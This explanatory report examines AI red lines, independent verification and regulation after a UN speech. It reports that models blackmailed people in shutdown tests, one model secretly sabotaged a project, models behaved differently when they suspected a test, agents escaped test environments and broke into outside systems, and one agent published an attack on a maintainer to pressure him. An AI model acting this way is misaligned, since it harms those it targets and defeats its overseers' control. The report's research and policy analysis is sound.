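The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in situations like those in the tests. The average rate of misconduct across three tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning for the decision, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of these examples, it fell to about 1%.

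Claude was also trained on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight, and Claude gives careful advice. Claude has no tools in these conversations and nothing of its own at stake. This training produced the same improvement as the largest set of test-like cases, with a set about one twenty-eighth the size. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment of misconduct, where training on test-like cases had not helped much.

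That difference matters more than the rates themselves. A developer who trains a model to pass a particular test may learn almost nothing about how it will behave elsewhere, and may also make the test useless as a warning. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such cases.

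Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AI behaving admirably. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. After the advice training, one model reasoned that an AI willing to blackmail its operators is "exactly the kind of AI that should be shut down".

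The researchers do not claim to have solved the wider problem. They tested a few scenarios, mostly on small and medium-sized models from one company, and they do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. That limitation matters because OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test when they broke into Hugging Face.

### Do newer models recognise the test?

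Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's test, according to The Next Web. There is less evidence for other companies' models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a small replication with GPT-5.4-nano, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None blackmailed anyone, but each had only six attempts, and a model that blackmails one time in ten would have about a 50% chance of never doing so in six attempts. Some answers also reached the length limit before the model had finished declining.

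According to the paper, the zeros occur because the scenario has become too well known. Developers have had plenty of time to train against it, and newer models may have read about it. A good result could therefore mean that a model won't blackmail people, or only that it recognises the test.

The June study had already found a sign of this. When the researchers asked Claude to judge whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged to be a test. This large gap is worrying, but it doesn't prove that Claude behaved better because it believed it was being tested, since the researchers did not assign these beliefs. A model already inclined to blackmail might also be less inclined to question the scenario.

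A model may also suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for detecting such suspicions. A model processes text as long lists of numbers. Anthropic trained one copy of Claude to describe those numbers in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. A description therefore scores well only if it preserves the information in the numbers. In blackmail tests where Claude behaved well and wrote nothing about being tested, the descriptions included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

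The method found signs of such suspicion in 26% of cases on a standard set of coding problems, compared with less than 1% of the real conversations Anthropic examined. The descriptions are sometimes wrong, so the company looks for recurring themes instead of trusting any single description. Still, the large difference suggests that tests don't represent ordinary use well.

Some of the improvement is probably real. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training predated the June study's publication, so they could not have read about it. The models might have detected that they were being tested, but that would not easily explain why advice about other people's dilemmas made them behave better.

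Models do not always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed twelve models in a simulated AI project to which the model had objected. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined the project in 11 of 20 runs, including 7 of the 12 in which it mentioned that it might be in a test and 4 of the other 8. Ten of the twelve models never secretly sabotaged the project. The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario as they went, so the results can't be used to rank the models, but they show that removing blackmail from one test had not removed the broader problem.

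### Is there a case outside a test?

Nobody appears to have documented a deployed AI model blackmailing a person to avoid being turned off. In the closest real case, from February 2026, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published an article attacking him personally, which Lynch and colleagues describe as an attempt to coerce him into changing his mind.

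It is unclear how far the agent acted on its own. In a reply to Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), a blog post about the case, a reader named Daniel Feenberg pointed out that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its instructions. The agent's operator later came forward, and the maintainer, whose account appears in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), continued to describe the attack as autonomous. In any case, it was an ugly attempt at pressure, but it differed from what Türk described because the agent attacked without first making a threat and its own survival was not at stake.

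During a test, another agent invented online identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed the incident in August, according to *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026).

Companies could learn more by searching the records of agents at work for threats and other attempts at coercion, since models seem to suspect a test much less often in real use. They would have to protect customers' privacy, and they might need to search a very large number of records to find a rare behaviour.

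### Disposition and power

Blackmail of this kind takes little skill. A model only has to read some emails, notice that one is damaging and write a threat. Models now well over a year old could do it, while the far more capable ones that followed mostly don't in the same test. If blackmail were a sign of too much power, the rate should have gone up as models became more capable.

The training experiments separate the two more clearly, because they changed how often a model misbehaved without making it noticeably less capable. Researchers have also changed the rate by directly altering a model's internal state. In an experiment described by The Decoder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. The rate rose when researchers strengthened a pattern associated with despair and fell when they strengthened one associated with calm. The 22% rate is well above the near-zero rate that Kutasov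 and colleagues give for Sonnet 4.5, probably because the experiment used an earlier version of the model.

So Türk's example is evidence of a bad disposition, which "too powerful" doesn't describe. Power does affect how much harm such a model can do. A model that can only write emails can threaten one executive, but it would have more to threaten with if it also controlled payments or servers. Anthropic made a similar point in 2025, when it judged Claude Opus 4 about as likely to misbehave overall as its predecessors but somewhat riskier, because it was more capable and people would probably give it more powerful tools.

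Bad dispositions could also be harder to detect in more capable models. Claude Opus 4 nearly always described its misconduct openly, which somewhat reassured Anthropic, but a more capable model might hide its own.

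## Red lines and independent verification

Türk asked for red lines without proposing any. His remark about AI that escapes or blackmails comes closest to one, but it would need a lot of work before anyone could enforce it.

A workable red line defines an act or an ability, sets a threshold, gives someone the job of checking and attaches a consequence. A speed limit, for example, sets a maximum speed for driving and is binding because police measure speeds and fine drivers who exceed it.

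### Turning an escape into a rule

If governments agreed that AI must never escape its test environment, they would have to define "escape". OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, whereas Anthropic's and Meta's models used internet access they had been given by mistake. A rule against breaking through a barrier would cover only OpenAI's case, although outsiders suffered break-ins in all of them. A rule against entering other people's systems without permission would cover every case, and it seems better because it concerns the harm rather than how secure the test environment was.

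A government can't fine a model, so the rule has to bind the developer, even though the developer did not order the break-in. The ban then becomes a duty to contain models properly, which is ordinary safety regulation.

Governments could instead ban any model that is able to escape its test environment. But whether a model can escape depends on how well the environment is built, so testers would need a standard one, like the barrier used in car crash tests. They would have to keep its details secret and rebuild it as models improved. Escaping also takes skill at finding security flaws, which people who defend hospitals and power grids want their own AI to have.

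Setting the threshold is also difficult. Anthropic's models broke into real systems in about one of every 23,500 test runs. Under a limit of one in 10,000, Anthropic would have passed even though its models broke into three organisations' systems. A limit of zero is easier to defend to the victims, but it would penalise careful developers, because those that test more are more likely to exceed it. A threshold based on severity would probably work better than one based on frequency. For example, a model that reaches the internet without permission could trigger a report, and one that enters somebody else's system could trigger a halt.

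Independent verification can't depend on affected organisations to report intrusions. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems, but at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not notice. An inspector would need the developer's own records, including those for models that never go on sale, and plenty of time to read them.

The consequence of crossing a red line has to deter violations without giving companies a reason to avoid looking for them. Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records, and a heavy automatic penalty would discourage the next company from doing that. Some aviation regulators, who face a similar problem, are more lenient with pilots who promptly report their own mistakes. An AI regulator could halt the run in every case but punish only concealment and neglect. Somebody other than the developer should decide when the run may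 resume, because the developer loses money every day it is halted.

The full rule might require a developer to stop any run in which a model enters an outside system without permission, report the incident within days, and resume only after independent investigators have found the cause. Governments could enforce this rule, but it is much more modest than "AI must never escape", and its only absolute part is the duty to stop.

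### Limits on use and limits on ability

The EU already has some red lines, and nearly all of them concern what people do with AI. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned a list of practices, including:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause serious harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour or character and then treating them badly in unrelated settings
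- predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile alone
- collecting face images in bulk from the web or security cameras to build recognition databases
- reading employees' or students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by their faces or other biometric data to infer their race, religion or sexual orientation

The Act also bans live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious cases such as a search for a missing child. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher.

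Rules like these are comparatively easy to write and enforce because they cover what a person or company does to someone else, which usually leaves evidence. They apply however capable the AI is, so even a crude scoring program can break them. They also fit the usual work of a human rights office. But they do almost nothing about an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes, and the Act exempts military and national security uses.

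Limits on a model's abilities apply before anyone has misused it. They are harder to write because most dangerous abilities also have good uses, and harder to check because a test can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. AI companies have still written some for themselves. OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" of a model with critical hacking abilities until it has specified strong enough safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". This wording lets a company carry on once it judges its own safeguards adequate, so the thresholds set conditions for continuing rather than absolute prohibitions.

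Türk's examples of escape and blackmail don't fit either group well, because a model does these things without being asked and needs both the ability and the inclination. The same OpenAI model could be far less inclined to attack under ordinary instructions, so a ban on the ability would also cover the well-behaved version. If governments banned the conduct instead, inspectors would have to rely on tests that models sometimes recognise as tests.

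### The Global Call

The best-known campaign for AI red lines began a year before Türk's speech. On 22 September 2025, as governments gathered in New York for the General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, and The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. The signers urged governments to agree on red lines and make them operational, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

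By mid-2026 the campaign had more than 300 individual signers and 90 organisations. The signers include Mary Robinson, who held Türk's post from 1997 to 2002, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai and several Chinese research institutes also signed, which at least shows that the idea has support in both of the main host countries.

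The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, but it offers examples. Its examples of limits on use would keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons and ban weapons that kill without meaningful human control. They would also prohibit mass surveillance, AI that poses as a human, child sexual abuse images, and the manipulation of whole populations by AI more persuasive than any expert.

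It has four examples of limits on what it calls AI behaviours:

- no uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure
- no deployment of AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction
- no AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation
- no AI that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose meaningful control of it

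OpenAI's agents may not have crossed any of these lines in July. The company never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, so a limit on deployment would not have applied. The agents are not known to have copied themselves, and OpenAI could presumably have shut them down if it had noticed them sooner. They came closest to crossing the first line, if an accidental escape counts as a release and Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure. This is a serious gap in the red lines, because the break-in is the best real example of what the campaign wants to prevent.

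Existing and proposed limits also differ a lot in how many of the four parts they have:

| Limit | What it forbids | Threshold | Who checks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on social scoring | Scoring people's behaviour or character | Unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or in an unrelated setting | National authorities | Fines of up to 7% of worldwide sales |
| OpenAI's limit on hacking ability | Further development of the model | A "critical" level that OpenAI defines | OpenAI | OpenAI halts its own work |
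| Global Call's example on self-copying | Developing or deploying such AI | "Significantly" improving itself; otherwise any unauthorised copying | A proposed international body | Left to a treaty and national laws |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Developing, making, storing or using chemical weapons | Any toxic chemical intended for a banned purpose | International inspectors | Loss of treaty rights; grave cases go to the UN Security Council |

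The campaign reports holding six workshops and talking with diplomats from more than twenty countries in roughly its first six months. It says the same six dangers came up independently at every workshop, including loss of control, hacking and help with weapons of mass destruction. These closely match the campaign's own examples, so the organisers may have influenced the result. It is also easier to agree on a list of dangers than to act on it.

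With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not agreed on the red lines that the signers asked for. In its answers to common questions, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes a more modest fallback, in which a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers would open negotiations by the end of the year. This was more realistic, because treaties with inspectors usually take many years, but it has not happened either.

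### Why the supply chain matters

The host countries could settle many issues between themselves. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But two days after the Global Call came out, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. If the United States won't negotiate, influence would most naturally come from the countries that supply the hardware.

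Surprisingly few companies supply the leading AI chips and the parts and equipment needed to make them. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips, and TSMC manufactures them, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips, and it gets their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Japan supplies many of the light-sensitive chemicals and the equipment that applies them.

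A frontier developer needs all of this, so any of these countries could in principle export only to buyers who accept inspections. Chips are also much easier to count than copies of a program. Türk was therefore right to ask for more than an agreement between Washington and Beijing. But Taiwan is a difficulty for any UN plan, because it makes most of the chips and isn't a UN member, so it has no vote in the General Assembly and can't be elected to the Council.

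Export controls suggest how strong this influence is. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, though it has relaxed some of the limits. The best Chinese models are still only months behind the leading closed ones. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers but have come nowhere near stopping them.

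Those controls were also aimed at one country, with Washington's encouragement. The Netherlands or South Korea would find it far harder to impose conditions on American companies. They would lose enormous sales, ASML depends on American parts, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. Supplier countries are more likely to help by tracking where the chips go, which inspectors would need to know under any agreement.

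### The Paris Call

Some governments and companies came together two months after Türk's speech. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 people, most of them by video, and published the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the first list of signers, with six countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

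OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face and several smaller companies signed the Paris Call. The Canadian list of signatories has ten companies and the Dutch list has nine, because the Dutch one omits Japan's Sakana AI without explanation. xAI isn't on either list. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did join the discussion.

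Turnout was mixed by Türk's standard of host and supplier countries. The signatories included the Netherlands and Japan, which are important suppliers, and Britain, France and Canada, which have notable AI companies or laboratories. But neither of the two main host countries signed, nor did South Korea, whose AI governance Türk had praised.

The declaration makes some useful promises. Developers commit to having a way to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", which would cover research models like the one behind the July break-in. The signers will publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels. The signers also name loss of control as a risk, so they share at least part of Türk's worry.

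The promises get weaker where keeping them would be harder. Developers will support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company that already allows outside evaluators can continue its current practice. On incidents, the signers see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The French and Dutch texts list verification among the matters that need immediate results, but the word is missing from that sentence in the Canadian version.

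The declaration has almost none of the four parts of a red line. It doesn't forbid any act or ability, or set a threshold, a deadline or a penalty. The signers do promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but that means little in a country without such standards. The phrases "red lines" and "human rights" never appear in it. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, which helps run the Global Call, complained that the declaration lacked teeth. The complaint is fair, though a stricter text would probably have had fewer signers.

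### Autonomous weapons as a warning

In the same speech, Türk backed a ban on autonomous weapons, a red line that governments have discussed for much longer. He was horrified by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August, and said Ukraine had reportedly field-tested such weapons too.

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Ifri's *« Robots tueurs »* (2026), an editorial from a French foreign policy institute, explains that the treaty's 128 members had to decide at their November conference in Geneva whether to start negotiating an agreement.

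The UN arms conference on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate for government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). States will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. They decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover the weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) calls the result watered down.

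Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a ban, counts 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST describes those states as supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate.

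This is discouraging for AI red lines, because autonomous weapons should be an easier subject. The forbidden act is fairly clear, most states say they want rules, and there are now reports of deaths. But states still disagree about the definition. In a 2022 working paper, one of China's conditions for calling a weapon unacceptable was that nobody could stop it once it had started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban on that basis would restrict them very little.

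Supporters of a ban could work outside the consensus treaty, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s. The landmine ban's supporters wrote their own treaty in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China, and most countries joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because they fear Russia. A similar AI treaty would also leave out nearly all the leading developers, unless supplier countries used their exports to pressure them.

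AI red lines have one advantage over a weapons ban, because rival governments have a selfish reason to respect limits meant to prevent loss of control. An army may gain a lot from a drone that needs no operator, but no government benefits from an AI system it can't shut down. Governments may still take the risk if they think caution means losing the race, and some seem to think so.

### Outsiders inside the companies

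Independent verification has moved faster than red lines, mostly because companies can arrange it without a treaty. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

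OpenAI followed in November with four groups: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for examining how AI behaves; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

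These arrangements provide much of what Türk asked for. A resident evaluator can examine a model before its release, read internal records and ask the people who trained it what happened. Such an evaluator might have recognized the warning signs before July's break-in or, like OpenAI's own staff, missed their importance.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks, which makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. Bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and although it can publish a damning report, Anthropic would decide what to do about it. A company could also presumably decline to renew the arrangement when it expires, and companies that never invite anyone, which may be the ones that most need checking,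 face no examination.

METR's presence in both companies should make their practices easier to compare. It also shows how few organisations can do this work. There would probably not be enough inspectors if every large developer had to admit them next year.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This fixes the worst weakness of the voluntary arrangements, which is that developers can decline them.

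But an annual audit is slow for companies that release several models a year, and it won't start for more than a year. If auditors only check whether a company followed its own safety plan, a company with a weak plan can pass. And if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies usually do with their accountants, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Resident evaluators and compulsory audits would work better together, with the evaluators finding problems early and the law requiring companies to let them in.

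### Vague limits, cheating and invisible software

Sceptics say that phrases such as "meaningful human control" are too vague to enforce. The Global Call's organisers reply that scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions, and that some have started. In March 2026 the international body that enforces the chemical weapons ban reported on how people could misuse AI in its field, and its findings could become the basis for specific limits. Starting with a principle and defining it later is reasonable, and most treaties developed that way. But the definitions decide what a red line forbids, so supporters can't yet claim that states agree on more than the slogan.

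A second worry is that rivals will sign and then cheat. The campaign answers that even hostile governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders, and points out that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the ban on biological weapons both date from the Cold War. The biological weapons ban is a poor example because it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

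The ban on chemical weapons is a better precedent. Its inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. That total excludes undeclared weapons, and Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Inspections can miss some violations and still be worthwhile, as long as they catch big ones early enough for others to respond. Whether they could do that with AI depends on how quickly a violator could gain a decisive lead, which nobody knows.

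The hardest objection to independent verification is that inspectors can't inspect software the way they inspect missiles. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Inspectors could search a country for years without finding a copy.

Proponents reply that inspectors should look for the hardware, since training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips in buildings that use as much power as a town. Yonadav Shavit described one way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a log of the whole training run. Inspectors would take records from a sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the log matched. Countries would also track chip sales so that nobody could quietly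 build up a large supply, which would make the supplier countries essential to the scheme.

Governments have accepted quite intrusive inspections before. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it. The factory's managers presumably worried that inspectors might steal their secrets, as AI developers would, but the American and Soviet governments found terms both could accept.

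Shavit's method would show how much training a company did and roughly what kind, but not whether the model will break into someone else's servers, which depends on the tendencies it acquired in training. It would also miss someone who runs a stolen or downloaded model on a modest number of chips. Hardware inspections could enforce a limit on the size of training runs fairly well, but to enforce Türk's red line against escape, inspectors would also have to test the models and read the developers' records.

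## The laws and UN bodies Türk credited with progress

Türk asked the Council "where is the action?" on AI, then welcomed four examples of action. Two are new UN bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which cannot compel governments or companies to do anything. The other two, the European Commission's action against online platforms and South Korea's governance of AI, are based on laws that carry fines, though South Korea's fines are very small.

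### The Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Dialogue and the Panel in August 2025, in a resolution it adopted without a vote. The resolution limited both to civilian uses of AI. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, academics and campaigners. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027.

Most of the Dialogue's work happens in themed sessions, up to two at a time, each with one chair from a government and one from outside government. A panel of experts speaks first, then delegates who signed up in advance. Their suggestions can go into a summary by the Dialogue's two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, according to the format printed with the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, a machine-made transcript of one session. A chairs' summary commits nobody, because governments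 don't negotiate its wording or vote on it.

Canada's ambassador described a proposed law that would require companies to prove a chatbot is safe before children could use it. A Moroccan minister said governments are used to regulating dangers outside people, such as pollution, but can't easily measure what an algorithm does to a child's mind. Linda Bonyo, who runs an African legal organisation, spoke for Kenyan gig workers managed by algorithms and said African participants had struggled to get visas for the meeting.

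Türk opened that session on 7 July, and his September question largely repeated what he said there. He called regulation guided by human rights the most obvious solution and complained that "somehow we keep skirting around it". He said the world had lost precious years on climate change because powerful players cast doubt on the science. He also said every country is part of AI's value chain, through its data, minerals, labour or markets. If he meant the same thing in September by "those involved in its supply chains", he was asking nearly every government to agree on red lines, which would be much harder than getting agreement from the few that make chips.

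In July Türk mentioned the growing security risks of powerful AI systems but said nothing about a risk to humanity's existence. Four days later OpenAI's agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers.

The Dialogue is most useful to countries that have no leading AI company, because they can raise questions there, though nobody is required to answer them. Kawamori's UN News article *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* quotes the Dialogue's Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, who said that frontier developers are basically concentrated in two countries and that this leaves the others with a lot of questions.

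### The Scientific Panel and its first report

The Panel has 40 experts from every region, who serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The General Assembly asked for a yearly report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe any, so the Panel summarises existing research and leaves the conclusions to governments. It has no right to examine a company's models or records.

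The Panel published its first report on 1 July. Bengio told Kawamori that evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI was growing. He said science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users".

This is a modest claim, since science can't guarantee the safety of most new technologies, and Bengio had warned about extinction for years before he joined the Panel. But it supports Türk's "could" and undermines his demand for "cast iron guarantees". If Bengio is right, no company can honestly give such a guarantee about its future models. Taken literally, Türk's demand would stop the development of more capable AI. He probably meant something looser, because he asked companies to reduce the risks, which assumes they will keep developing AI.

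The Panel's report covers loss of control and other subjects, including AI's effects on women and girls. Ressa worries most about lies. She called the loss of a shared sense of what is true an "information Armageddon" and said waiting was becoming more harmful.

The closest precedent is the UN's climate panel, which governments founded in 1988. It published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992. That was quick for diplomacy, but emissions kept rising for decades. The AI panel has less time, since developers release several new models in the time the climate panel took to write one report. The AI panel's first report was out of date on one important point within three weeks, when OpenAI disclosed the July break-in.

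### The European Commission

Türk praised the European Commission for holding online platforms to account but didn't say which decisions he meant. They probably fall under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create for people's rights, elections and children. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its annual global sales.

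The Commission issued its first fine under this law in December 2025. It fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million for selling blue "verified" badges that misled users, keeping a poor public record of its advertisements and obstructing researchers who wanted data. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X after people used Grok, X's built-in chatbot, to make sexualised images of real women and children. In February it told TikTok of its preliminary finding that features such as endless scrolling appeared to break the law because they were addictive.

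These cases suit a human rights speech, and the one about Grok concerns AI directly. But they are about what platforms do to their users, and none would have prevented an AI agent from breaking into another company's servers.

The Commission has a second set of powers that are closer to Türk's main worry. They took effect five weeks before his speech, but he did not praise them. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and publish a summary of their training data since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

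The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the EU market. The power to appoint experts is the closest legal equivalent to the independent verification Türk asked for, because a developer that refuses them risks a fine.

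Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists loss of control among the four risks signatories must assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds it. Companies that want European customers are therefore already subject to legal rules that treat loss of control as a serious risk. The main weakness of these rules is the exemption for research and testing, which may mean they don't cover the July break-in.

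But in November 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job or loan applicants, by up to 16 months. Those rules are the most relevant to the present harms that Türk covered in one sentence.

### South Korea's AI law

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers foreign companies whose AI affects the Korean market or users in Korea, and large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country. The law exempts systems used only for defence or national security.

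The law imposes three main sets of duties. Companies must tell people when a product uses generative AI and label realistic fake images, sound and video. Providers of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring, lending and energy, must manage the risks, be able to explain the results and keep a person in charge. Developers of very large models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and monitor safety incidents.

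The duty to keep a person in charge is close to what Türk asked for in July, when he said that human oversight requires an identified person with the competence, time and independence to do the job and the power to stop the system. A company could satisfy a weaker rule by having somebody approve hundreds of decisions an hour.

South Korea's rules for the largest models resemble the EU's, but the penalties differ enormously:

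| | EU rules for general-purpose models | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training size that triggers the safety duties | More than 10^25 calculations | At least 10^26 calculations, along with other criteria |
| Start of enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 22 January 2026, but with no fines for at least a year |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
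| What the regulator can order | Reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model | Stop or correct a violation |

South Korea can't directly fine a developer for neglecting the safety duties. It can fine a company only for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative or disobeying an order, so the science ministry would first have to order the developer to correct the problem. A $20,000 fine would matter little to a company that spends billions on computing, but the company might well care about a public order from the government of a country that makes much of the memory in its chips.

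The Korean law had been in force for less than eight months when Türk praised it, and the government had promised to hold off on fines so that companies could adapt. The law may turn out well, but he had little evidence of what it had achieved. It is also partly meant to promote the Korean AI industry, which helps explain the light penalties.

### How governments answered in Geneva

The Council limited each speaker in the general debate on Türk's update to a minute and a half to save money, according to the United Nations' *Organizational meeting of the sixty-third session of the Human Rights Council*, an August transcript.

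The European Union (2026) replied on 8 September. Its ambassador congratulated Türk on his new term, promised steady support for his office and discussed executions, Syria, Tunisia, Georgia and several other countries, but didn't mention AI. It wasn't left out for lack of room, since the written statement is roughly a thousand words, far more than anyone could read aloud in 90 seconds. The EU has the strictest AI law of any major power and Türk had just praised the Commission, so this was an easy chance to support him on AI.

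Governments mainly use that debate to discuss particular countries, so their silence on AI there doesn't prove indifference. They dealt with AI separately through resolutions. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported on the day of the speech that countries were bringing the Council competing proposals on governing AI.

On 6 October, the Council adopted a resolution by consensus on the implications of AI for human rights. Bangladesh led the effort with Algeria, Austria, Egypt, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal, according to a Bangla-language report by bdnews24 (2026) that draws on a statement from Bangladesh's mission in Geneva. The sponsors had presented the text at a meeting in August, before Türk spoke, so his speech did not prompt it.

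La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), a Swiss news agency report, summarises the resolution, which calls for AI systems to comply with international law at every stage, from development to use. A person should check any decision in which AI plays a part, and it must be clear who is responsible. States should consider human rights when they write AI laws, and developing countries should be able to take part in discussions about regulation. The resolution also calls for technical capacity not to end up in the hands of a few actors, according to Velez's *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters* (2026), an assessment for the International Commission of Jurists. Türk made the same point less diplomatically in his complaint about a handful of men.

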